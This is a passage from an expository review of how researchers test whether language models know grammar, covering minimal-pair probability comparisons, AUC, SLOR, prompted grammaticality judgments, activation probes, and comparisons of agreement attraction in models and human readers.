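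P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and over g = 0 and g = 1

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they follow the grammar (g = 1) or make an error (g = 0). P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the exact string s.

Some assumptions make the sum manageable. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording. A string is grammatical if it is that wording for some message, and ungrammatical if it is not the wording of any. Errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, and usually leave the string close to what the writer intended. If K different errors are possible, each particular one has a probability of about ε/K. Nearly all of the probability then comes from one source for each kind of string:

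P(grammatical string) ≈ P(its message)

P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε/K) × P(all messages whose correct wording is one error away)

In these terms, a minimal pair consists of the grammatical wording of a message and an ungrammatical string that is one error away and very probably expresses the same message. The probability of the message appears in both lines, so it cancels in the ratio, leaving about K/ε. The grammatical sentence should therefore be more probable by roughly the same factor whether the message is ordinary or bizarre.

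Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight are grammatical. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "the moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "the moon emerge", presumably because people write far more about one moon than about several.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the message about one moon is 1,000 times as probable as the message about several, and that each particular error has a probability of 1 in 100. Counting the message about several moons as 1 unit gives these probabilities:

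| String | Grammatical? | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The moon emerge | no | 1/100 × (1,000 + 1) | 10 |
| The moons emerge | yes | 1 | 1 |
| The moons emerges | no | 1/100 × (1,000 + 1) | 10 |

These are the probabilities of text by writers who know the rule and seldom break it, yet "the moon emerge" is ten times as probable as "the moons emerge". A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would rank the two as GPT-2 does, so the ranking isn't evidence that GPT-2 lacks the rule. The fair comparison is between "the moon emerge" and "the moon emerges", which is 100 times as probable.

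The last row is awkward for ordinary agreement tests, though. These tests usually keep the subject and change the verb, which here means comparing "the moons emerge" with "the moons emerges". The grammatical form again has the lower probability, by 1 to 10, because "the moons emerges" could be a mistaken version of "the moon emerges". Hu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the strings of interest are not close to the wording of a much more probable message. Their own example violates this assumption, because the seven minimal pairs they count include "the moons emerge" with "the moon emerge".

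In practice, writers probably put a plural ending on the wrong noun much less often than they get a verb wrong, which would shrink the last row. Still, the safest test items have subjects that are about equally natural in the singular and the plural, such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", but not "the moon" and "the moons".

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and a small GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for Chinese.

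The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. If probability depended on grammaticality alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have the same probability, close to zero. The researchers found a strong positive correlation in both languages, though it was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning. They measured that difference by the distance between vectors from a separate model trained to represent sentence meaning.

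The second prediction is that when two sentences share a message, the difference between their log-probabilities should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find them. The researchers used existing ratings, on a seven-point scale, of sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook of Chinese syntax. They first discarded the most loosely matched pairs, such as one that matched a sentence about bruised apples with "the submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The correlation appeared in both English and Chinese. It was weaker for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly so in Chinese.

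The third prediction is the reply to Leivada and colleagues. If the sentences are pooled instead of paired, differences between messages should outweigh the effect of grammaticality, and probability should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones poorly.

Researchers measure this separation with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Here are three pairs with invented log-probabilities:

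| Pair | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −24 |
| 2 | −30 | −36 |
| 3 | −50 | −58 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher probability in every pair, so accuracy on pairs is 100%. AUC compares each grammatical sentence with all three ungrammatical ones. The first grammatical sentence is more probable than all three, the second than two and the third than one, so the AUC is 6 out of 9, or 0.67. The best cut-off classifies only four of the six sentences correctly. The same probabilities can therefore give a perfect score on pairs and a low AUC.

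The real results followed this pattern. Both English models got about 80% of the pairs right, but AUC never exceeded 0.75.

### Correcting for length and frequency

Raw probability cannot provide a cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so if an ungrammatical string has probability *p*, at most 1/*p* strings can be at least that probable. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences because it has no longest one, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. This applies to any model that gives ungrammatical strings some probability, however good its grammar is.

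Wang and colleagues discuss two sentences whose probabilities depend heavily on length. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" has nine words and a common kind of agreement error. The other sentence, about a key that had rusted too badly to go into its keyhole, has 18 words and no error. They cite a ratio of 146 trillion between the two probabilities in GPT-2, but name the longer sentence as the more probable one. That is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts their point. A ratio of 146 trillion is about 47 bits, or roughly five bits for each extra word.

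Several corrections remove the effect of length, and some also remove the effect of word frequency. In the table, N is the number of tokens in the sentence, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and P(w) is how often the token w occurs in ordinary text.

| Score | Formula | Corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log P(s) | neither |
| Mean log-probability | log P(s) ÷ N | length |
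| Comparison with random tokens | log P(s) + N log V | length |
| Comparison with token frequencies | log P(s) − Σ log P(w) | length and frequency |
| SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio) | [log P(s) − Σ log P(w)] ÷ N | length and frequency |

The third and fourth scores are Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. Here they compare the model with a process that draws tokens at random, either with equal probability or in proportion to their frequency. SLOR is the average amount by which the preceding context raises the log-probability of each token.

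In Futrell's example, "the ancient crustaceans expired" has a log-probability of −55 bits and "snails died the old" has −49. If each word is one token, the means are −13.75 and −12.25, so the ungrammatical sentence still scores higher after correcting for length. SLOR also corrects for word frequency, by subtracting the sum of the words' log frequencies before dividing by length. If those sums were −60 for the first sentence and −50 for the second (invented figures), because "crustaceans" is so rare, SLOR would be 5/4 = 1.25 for the grammatical sentence and 1/4 = 0.25 for the ungrammatical one, so the grammatical sentence would score higher.

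Mean log-probability and SLOR consistently separated real sentences better than the other scores, but neither had an AUC above 0.75. Neither score corrects for how plausible the message is.

### How far the reply goes

Hu and colleagues answer the argument about cut-offs well. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the probabilities of text by competent writers would have no cut-off that separated the grammatical sentences in a pool from the ungrammatical ones, so this failure can't show that a model lacks grammar.

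Poor separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can't show that a model has grammar either, because a model with no grammar would separate them just as badly. The correlation within pairs is also weak evidence, because two sentences that share nearly all their words will have similar probabilities in almost any model, including one that only counts short word sequences. The match with human ratings is more informative, but a model could partly match them by recognising familiar phrases. The three predictions support the framework's account of where probabilities come from, but they don't show how a particular model computes its probabilities.

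The framework therefore justifies comparing probabilities within a pair, but a higher probability for the correct form doesn't by itself show why the model assigned it. Finding the reason still requires attractors, nonce words and controls for verb frequency.

The framework also helps explain a puzzle that Hu and colleagues raise. Language models almost always write grammatically, yet they rank many ungrammatical sentences above grammatical ones. A model will seldom produce an ungrammatical string if all such strings together have only a small share of the probability, but many of those strings can still be more probable than a given grammatical sentence about a rare topic, such as crustaceans.

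Hu and colleagues respond to the complaint that people don't need pairs of sentences to judge grammar by arguing that a test should suit what it tests. They borrow the example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This is a fair defence of the method, but Leivada and colleagues are right that people can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, and that its probability alone isn't enough to do this. A model might still be able to make that judgement, either by answering a question about the sentence or through information in its activations.

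### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. They asked about each sentence ten times, which produced 800 answers per model. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracy and share of "yes" answers they report.

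| Model | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), November 2022 | 69% | 51% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), January 2023 | 95% | 84% | 55.6% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 82% | 68% | 57.0% |

The models said "yes" 74.7% of the time overall, and often changed their answer when asked about the same sentence again. Eighty people were more consistent than the models and far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences. They also became more accurate as the sentences were repeated, but the models did not.

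Agreement sentences with a plural attractor were the only type on which the models rejected ungrammatical examples more often than chance. Dentella and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the models know the rule that a verb agrees with its subject. They think the models could have matched the verb with a noun that suits its meaning, as "dogs" suits "bark".

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct means comparing P("yes" | question and sentence) with P("no" | question and sentence), rather than comparing the probabilities of two sentences. To answer correctly, the model has to apply the meaning of "grammatically correct" to the sentence it is shown. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could conjugate every verb correctly and still fail. A general bias towards "yes" also affects every answer, but would cancel out if one compared the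 answers for two sentences.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it questions, and found that models generally did worse when asked. The more the question differed from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the model's probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that a model has failed to learn the grammar.

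Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) then re-examined the 80 sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each sentence with a matching grammatical or ungrammatical version and compared the probabilities in the two GPT-3 models. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except center embedding, as in "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People scored only 47.1% on the center-embedded sentences. Surprisal differences within pairs also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

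They also repeated the questions with the wording used for the human participants, who had to answer "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it was not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the humans. Some of the humans' "errors" may be differences of opinion about English. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which are classed as ungrammatical in the test.

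Dentella, Günther and Leivada dispute this result. The sentences were online before the second test, so the newer models might have seen them in training. They also point to strange replies, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which the re-analysis counted as a "C". But removing such replies mostly affects the two GPT-3 models, and the critics accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better.

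Later results confirm that models vary widely in how well they answer questions about grammaticality. Arčon and colleagues describe MELA, a 2024 benchmark in ten languages, on which recent models made human-like acceptability judgments, though open models did much worse than closed ones. White and Arase found that asking newer open models worked better than comparing probabilities on the hardest agreement sentences. Wang and colleagues gave six open models a few worked examples before each question, and the two smallest still answered almost at random on BLiMP. Those models had not been trained as assistants, which probably made questions especially hard for them.

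Wang and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from 2026, to check 5,000 ordinary sentences and 5,000 they had garbled. It accepted 93.72% of the ordinary sentences and 6.28% of the garbled ones. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if Claude had chosen the better sentence of each pair instead of judging each separately. Garbled sentences are also easier to spot than a single wrong verb ending.

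### Searching the activations

Two studies from 2026 train probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probes use the model's activations at the end of the sentence, usually at the full stop, instead of its answers to questions or its output probabilities.

The simpler probe is in Li and Kim (2026), *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. It takes the average activation vector for a set of grammatical sentences, μ₁, and the average for a set of ungrammatical ones, μ₀. The difference between them is a direction in the space of activations:

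θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After subtracting the overall average from every vector, the probe classifies a new sentence with activations *x* as grammatical if θ · *x* is greater than 0. Suppose a model had just two activations, and the centred averages were (1, 0) for grammatical sentences and (−1, 0) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). A new sentence at (0.5, 4) gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as grammatical. Because the probe uses only the difference between two averages, it has little capacity to learn a complicated rule of its own.

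Li and Kim tested 25 models ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tried it on all 67 sentence types in BLiMP. The probe generally did better in larger models. It succeeded on 9 types in the smallest, Pythia-14M, and on 63 in Qwen3-14B.

To count as successful, a probe had to beat one fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points, so a score as low as 56% could qualify. In the five strongest models, successful probes averaged about 67% on English sentences. Most models contain the information, but this probe recovers only part of it.

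Li and Kim then tested whether the probe was merely detecting improbable sentences. They trained it on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of their material and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. If the probe were detecting probability, it should then have performed much worse on new sentences, but the largest average drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that models can't distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones, because every ungrammatical sentence in the training data was more probable than every grammatical one.

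The signal also appears at the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "these dogs likes to jump". Probes fitted at that word detected errors in all 25 models, while probes fitted at the word before it detected nothing. Probes fitted to one kind of error often detected others, though less accurately.

Grammaticality partly overlapped with plausibility. Probes fitted to grammatical contrasts succeeded on 11.2% of the sets that contrasted properties such as plausibility, truth and how easy a sentence is to picture, and probes fitted to those properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammatical sets. Probes fitted to one grammatical set succeeded on 55.9% of the other grammatical sets. To test whether this overlap explained the results, Li and Kim removed from θ the part that pointed in the same direction as these other properties, and the probe worked almost as well as before.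 When they instead removed a direction averaged from other grammatical probes, the probe no longer separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### A probe trained on garbled text

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of training data. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and old books and garbled each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a logistic classifier, which learns a weight for each activation, to tell the original sentences from the garbled ones. For each model, they used the layer that worked best on held-out garbled text.

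None of these changes deliberately created an agreement error, so the probe must generalise to succeed on BLiMP's agreement sentences. In the table, "probability" means the mean log-probability per token.

| Model | Pairs right: probability | Pairs right: probe | AUC: probability | AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82% | 94% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
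| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 83% | 97% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 83% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 79% | 91% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 88% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The AUC figures are relevant to the demand for judgments of single sentences. The probe separates unpaired agreement sentences much better than probability does, though still imperfectly. On pairs, its advantage may be partly due to the baseline, because a mean per token can favour a verb form that is split into more tokens. Comparing just the two verb forms might have done better. Probability also beat the probe on some other constructions, such as ellipsis.

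Probability did better than the probe, however, on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "the actor won the award" and "the actor won the battle". The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 across BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Adding probability as an input to the probe didn't consistently improve it. The probe therefore wasn't just measuring probability. But Wang and colleagues could also recover much of the information about probability from the same activations, so the models store that information as well as what the probe measures.

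The two studies' results differ somewhat on whether a probe is a better test than probability. In Li and Kim's comparison of pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones. Li and Kim used a simpler probe than Wang and colleagues did, and always applied it to the final layer, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the best layer, usually a middle one, so the difference in accuracy depends as much on the probes as on the models.

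### What a probe cannot show

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about grammaticality, but not that the model uses this information when choosing a verb. Li and Kim suggest that some of it may never reach the output probabilities, since in nearly all models their probe detected certain kinds of error better than probability did.

A probe also cannot show which rule produced the signal. A model that checks each verb against the nearest noun would register a mismatch in "the keys is", and a probe could learn to detect it. But the model would also wrongly register a mismatch in "the key to the cabinets is" and miss the one in "the key to the cabinets are". Researchers should therefore break down a probe's accuracy by attractor, as with any other score, but Wang and colleagues report a single figure for all of BLiMP's agreement sentences.

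Li and Kim acknowledge that they haven't linked their signal to any representation of sentence structure. In most linguistic theories, a sentence is ungrammatical because the rules can't assign it a structure. It is unknown how a model separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or why the probe can't detect some kinds of error.

The origin of the signal is also uncertain. Errors may cluster in the training text, as they would in posts by careless writers, and tracking whether the text so far is well formed would then help a model. Training text also contains language lessons and papers about grammaticality, including the BLiMP paper. Li and Kim avoided models trained as assistants for this reason, but they couldn't remove such documents from the other models' training text. They propose repeating the experiments on a model whose training text has been vetted for discussions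 of grammar.

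## Do errors like those people make count against a rule?

Fluent English speakers sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are missing". Psychologists call this agreement attraction, and they don't take it as a sign that the speaker lacks the rule that a verb agrees with its subject. A model that makes the same mistake might therefore have the rule too. But people's errors are infrequent and follow particular patterns, and some of models' errors look quite different.

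### Agreement attraction in people

Bock and Miller documented attraction in 1991 by asking people to repeat an opening such as "the key to the cabinets" and finish the sentence. People wrongly used a plural verb more often after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the key to the cabinet".

Arehalli and Linzen's 2024 study, *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, describes what later experiments found. Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones. Attractors in a prepositional phrase ("the demo tape from the popular rock singers") cause more errors than attractors in a relative clause ("the demo tape that promoted the rock singers"). Both findings come from a 1992 experiment by Bock and Cutting, in which people made errors less than 15% of the time even in the hardest conditions.

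Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009) found attraction in reading as well. Participants pressed a button to reveal each word, and the time between presses showed how long they spent on it. An ungrammatical verb normally slows readers down, but "were" slowed them less in sentences like "the slogan on the posters were designed" than in "the slogan on the poster were designed". The plural attractor made the error harder to notice. It did not slow readers down at the correct "was", and singular attractors after plural subjects had no reliable effect.

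Wagers and colleagues proposed that when readers meet an unexpected verb, they search memory for a subject that fits and sometimes find the attractor. On this account, readers have the rule and have stored the subject's number correctly, but the memory search goes wrong. The researchers concluded that readers don't simply store the wrong number for the subject, because that mistake would happen before the reader reached the verb and so should cause as much trouble with correct verbs as with incorrect ones.

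Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account. People use more plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles", where each member has a motorcycle, than after "the gang near the motorcycles". Lasri, Seminck and colleagues found that people also make more agreement errors when sentences are meaningless. Arehalli and Linzen say that no existing theory covers all the known effects.

### Which errors would count against a rule?

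Suppose a speaker applies the subject rule except during lapses, which occur in a share *e* of the cases where the subject and attractor differ in number. If the speaker guesses during a lapse, accuracy in these cases is 1 − *e*/2, which can't fall below 50%. If the speaker makes the verb agree with the attractor instead, accuracy is 1 − *e*, which can fall to zero.

An error rate of 15% would mean that *e* is 0.3 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, so the rule would still determine at least 70% of the verbs. If accuracy is reliably below 50%, which guessing can't explain, something other than the subject usually determines the verb in those sentences. Anyone who credits the speaker with the rule has to say what that something is.

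Other patterns are also hard to explain as lapses. Errors may match the predictions of a shortcut in every condition, as the errors of Marvin and Linzen's LSTM roughly did in object relative clauses. They may depend on a particular word, as when BERT almost always got "longs" wrong. They may also occur in short, simple sentences that put little strain on memory.

Whether a model has the rule is a separate question from whether its errors resemble people's. A program that analysed every sentence perfectly would follow the rule but imitate human speakers poorly, because it would show no attraction. Conversely, a program could show realistic attraction by merely reproducing human slips, without having the rule.

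### LSTMs and six experiments on people

Linzen and Leonard (2018) compared the errors of LSTMs and people. As Arehalli and Linzen report, the networks showed attraction, and plural attractors affected them more than singular ones, as in people. But unlike people, they did not make more errors when the attractor was in a prepositional phrase than when it was in a relative clause. These LSTMs had learned only to label the upcoming verb as singular or plural. This makes them hard to compare with language models or people, because both have to learn the rest of the language at the same time.

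Arehalli and Linzen therefore used LSTMs that predict words. They trained five on about 80 million words of Wikipedia and a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and another five that also learned to label how each word combines with its neighbours. They also tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

They simulated sentence completion by turning the probabilities of "is" and "are" into an error rate. If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.12 and "are" 0.03 after "the key to the cabinets", its error rate on that item is 0.03/0.15, or 20%. An ordinary agreement test would count this item as a pass. For the reading experiments, they used the verb's surprisal, which rises roughly in line with human reading time.

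The table shows which human results each kind of model reproduced. The first two rows come from the same experiment.

| Result in people | LSTM | LSTM with labels | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | yes | yes | yes |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases cause more errors than those in relative clauses | no difference | no difference | no difference |
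| In "the threat to the presidents of the companies", "presidents" interferes more than "companies" | opposite | opposite | yes |
| "The boy or the girls" gets more plural verbs than "the boys or the girl" | yes, but weaker | yes, but weaker | yes, but weaker |
| "The gang on the motorcycles" gets more plural verbs than "the gang near the motorcycles" | no difference | no difference | no difference |
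| With an ungrammatical verb, "girls" interferes more in "the waitress who sat near the girls" than in "the waitress who sat the girls" | no difference | no difference | yes |
| In a relative clause, an attractor outside it affects ungrammatical verbs but not grammatical ones | partly | partly | no significant effect on either |

The third row is the most relevant to the subject rule. "Companies" is next to the verb, but "presidents" is closer to the verb in the structure of the sentence, because the phrase about the companies is part of the phrase about the presidents. The structurally closer noun affects people more, whereas the noun next to the verb affected the LSTMs more. When an attractor was present, the LSTMs also often had error rates above 50%, which is far outside the human range. Both results suggest that the nearest noun influenced these networks too much.

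GPT-2's error rates in the demo-tape experiment were between 1.2% and 7.7%, no higher than people's. But it failed to reproduce several of the human patterns, so a lower error rate did not reliably come with more humanlike errors.

Training text can also affect how closely a network's errors resemble people's. LSTMs trained only on the *Wall Street Journal* made more errors with attractors in relative clauses than with those in prepositional phrases, the opposite of the human pattern. LSTMs of the same design trained only on Wikipedia showed no such difference. Plural attractors had a greater effect than singular ones in the Wikipedia models but not in the newspaper models.

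A superficial cue can also mislead people who know the rule. In the Russian phrase for "a box for paint", the noun "kraski" is singular but looks the same as the plural subject "paints". Slioussar (2018) found that such nouns cause attraction in Russian speakers. Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues (2024), in *Of Models and Men*, gave 512 of Slioussar's sentences to a Russian BERT and a Russian GPT model with 13 billion parameters. Their preliminary results suggest that a noun's visible form may affect the models more than its grammatical number does. This alone doesn't show that the models lack the rule, since the form affects people too.

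### Eleven transformers and human reading times

In March 2026, Titus von der Malsburg and Sebastian Padó published a broader comparison, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*. Earlier studies had mostly tested a single model on the sentences where people show attraction, so a model that showed attraction everywhere would have passed. Von der Malsburg and Padó also included sentences where people show no attraction.

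They took their sentences and reading times from Wagers and colleagues. Each sentence had eight versions, which varied whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the verb was grammatical, and whether the other noun matched the subject or was an attractor. The first experiment used 192 sentences with the other noun in a prepositional phrase, as in "the slogan on the posters", and reading times from 46 people. The second used 384 sentences like "the marines who the officer wants to promote" and reading times from 60 people. In these sentences, the verb is in the relative clause and the attractor, "marines", is outside it.

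The 11 models came from the GPT, GPT-2, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 series. With prepositional phrases, they behaved much like people. When the subject was singular, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the ungrammatical "were" in all 11 models, by 2.4 bits on average. Attractors had almost no effect on grammatical verbs. Nine models also showed an effect with plural subjects and ungrammatical verbs, though it averaged only about 0.4 bits. Wagers and colleagues had not found this in readers, but two studies of speech had found something similar.

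The models behaved much less like people on object relative clauses. People again showed attraction only for a singular subject with an ungrammatical verb, as in "the marines who the officer want to promote". Most models outside the XGLM series showed this effect, but nearly all showed other effects that people don't. In ten models, for example, the correct "want" was less surprising after "the marine who the officers" than after "the marines who the officers", although interference from "marine" should have made it more surprising. No model reproduced the whole human pattern, and results often differed between models. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

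That conclusion is about human reading. For the subject rule, it matters more whether the models still preferred the correct verb. The paper's regression estimates make it possible to calculate how many times as probable the correct form was, on average, as the incorrect one:

| Subject of the verb | No attractor | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, with a prepositional phrase | 149 | 31 |
| Plural, with a prepositional phrase | 49 | 38 |
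| Singular, in a relative clause | 13 | 6 |
| Plural, in a relative clause | 156 | 187 |

The correct form was well ahead in every row. The human-like effect is the drop from 149 to 31, which would rarely change the answer in an agreement test. With plural subjects in relative clauses, where the models differed so much from people, attractors did not reduce the correct form's advantage at all. Reading times unlike people's are therefore poor evidence that these models lack the rule. Singular subjects in relative clauses are more of a concern, although some of the difference is probably because plain forms like "want" are more common than forms like "wants". These figures are also averages, so they could hide individual sentences or models for which the wrong form was ahead.

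The same figures make the human-like result weaker evidence of a human-like memory process. A ratio of 149 to 1 gives "were" about 0.7% of the two forms' combined probability, and a ratio of 31 to 1 gives it about 3.1%. That increase alone lowers the surprisal of "were" by 2.2 bits. The share of "was" falls from 99.3% to 96.9%, which raises its surprisal by only 0.04 bits. The logarithm in surprisal can therefore explain why the effect is large on ungrammatical verbs and nearly absent on grammatical ones.

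This also weakens an argument that Arehalli and Linzen make about LSTMs. They found a larger effect on ungrammatical verbs than on grammatical ones, and inferred that some errors must arise after the network has stored the subject's number. But slight uncertainty in the stored number would produce the same difference. If human reading time is proportional to surprisal, the point may also apply to people.

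### Why might the two constructions differ?

One explanation von der Malsburg and Padó consider is that the models' probabilities may be less reliable in the second experiment, which used verbs like "want" that are harder to predict than the forms of "be" in the first. If so, larger models should do better, but the two Gemma 3 models, one of them the largest in the study, differed most from people, while the GPT models were closer.

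Multilingual training might be responsible, since the GPT models learned mainly from English and most of the others from many languages, but it caused no such problem in the first experiment. Von der Malsburg and Padó also suggest, more speculatively, that attraction depends on low-level details of human memory. Transformers store and retrieve information differently, so they may behave like people in simple constructions but not in complex ones.

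The models had between about 120 million and 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose this range because earlier work had found that larger models predict human reading times less well. That makes sense for a study of reading, but the results don't show how models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters would handle these sentences. None of the models had been further trained as assistants, and all the sentences were in English.

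### Could models be copying people's errors?

Von der Malsburg and Padó's last explanation is that the models have learned to predict the attraction errors people make in the training text. A model that predicts text well should give "are" some probability after "the key to the cabinets", because people sometimes write it.

Some of GPT-2's results fit this explanation. In Arehalli and Linzen's simulation of sentences with subjects like "the threat to the presidents of the companies", its error rates ranged from 1.9% to 9.2%, compared with about 1.3% to 9.6% in people. GPT-2's rates might be a reasonable forecast of how often people make these errors. If so, they would not count against a rule or show that GPT-2 has a memory like ours.

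Copying can't explain every error. A model that accurately reproduced human error rates would fail an item in an agreement test only if people got that kind of sentence wrong more than half the time, so the LSTMs' error rates of over 50% in simple sentences must have another cause. Copying also probably doesn't explain the strong attraction in LSTMs trained only on the *Wall Street Journal*, since professional editors catch many such errors. And it can't easily explain effects in relative clauses that appear in models but not in people.

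A direct test would be to remove attraction errors from a large training text, train a new model on the rest and measure attraction again. If the effect stayed the same size, copying those errors could not be the main cause. The errors would be hard to find, because a program that finds them must itself identify the subject of every verb.

### The dispute over nested clauses

The most serious failures involve a clause inside another clause. In "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the outer verb "are" agrees with "keys" and the inner verb "holds" agrees with "man". A reader has to keep track of two subjects at once, and the inner subject sits between two plural nouns.

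Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, predicted that LSTMs would fail on the inner verb. They had found that an LSTM uses only a few of its 1,300 units to carry a subject's number past other nouns. Once the outer subject occupies those units, the network has no reliable place to store the inner subject's number. In "the keys that the man holds are red", the inner verb immediately follows its subject, so other units with a shorter memory can help. They can no longer help when "near the cabinets" separates "man" from "holds".

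The prediction held in an Italian LSTM. When the two subjects differed in number, the model did worse than chance on the inner verb of the longer sentences, usually choosing the form that fitted the outer subject. The researchers then tested 61 Italian-speaking students. The students also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. But they stayed slightly above chance on the inner verb of the longer sentences (p = 0.028). Guessing would produce a result like this about 3% of the time.

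Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test with transformers. In English they used four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They also tried two Italian transformers, but these did so badly on the simpler sentences that the researchers thought the models were undertrained. The GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb of the shorter English sentences. Adding three words, such as "near the cabinets", made all four do worse than chance on that verb in one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns.

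In that combination, the inner subject is singular and the other two nouns are plural. The RoBERTa models also fell below chance in the reverse case, with a plural inner subject and two singular nouns. The next table shows what three simple strategies would do with the inner verb, which should always agree with the second noun. S stands for a singular noun and P for a plural one.

| Nouns | First noun | Nearest noun | Majority of the nouns |
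|---|---|---|---|
| S S S, P P P | right | right | right |
| S S P, P P S | right | wrong | right |
| S P P, P S S | wrong | right | right |
| S P S, P S P | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The transformers fell below chance only in the last row, where every strategy fails. A model that matched the verb to just the first noun or just the nearest one would also have failed in another row. The results look more like a majority vote, or like attraction from two nouns at once. All the GPT-2 models also favoured plural verbs, which could explain why they failed on P S P but not on S P S. The below-chance result is therefore real but limited to one of the eight combinations. A model that got every P S P sentence wrong and everything else right would still score 87.5% over all eight.

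Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison with people was unfair. The students had received instructions and 40 practice sentences before each of their two sessions, and were told after every sentence whether their answer was right. The models were given only the test sentences. Lampinen tested the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, putting example sentences before each test item.

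Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, summarises the results. With only two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both models significantly. Here are the three designs side by side:

| | People | GPT-2 and RoBERTa | Chinchilla |
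|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 61 Italian speakers | six English models | 7 and 70 billion parameters |
| Task | report errors in sentences shown word by word | compare the probabilities of two verb forms | compare verb forms after example sentences |
| Preparation | instructions, 40 practice sentences per session, feedback | none | two or eight examples |
| Inner verb in the longer sentences | just above chance | below chance when both other nouns mismatched (GPT-2 only with a singular subject) | as good as people or better |

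Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. According to Millière, people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after the practice session. Their overall score may therefore partly reflect what they learned during the 540-sentence experiment.

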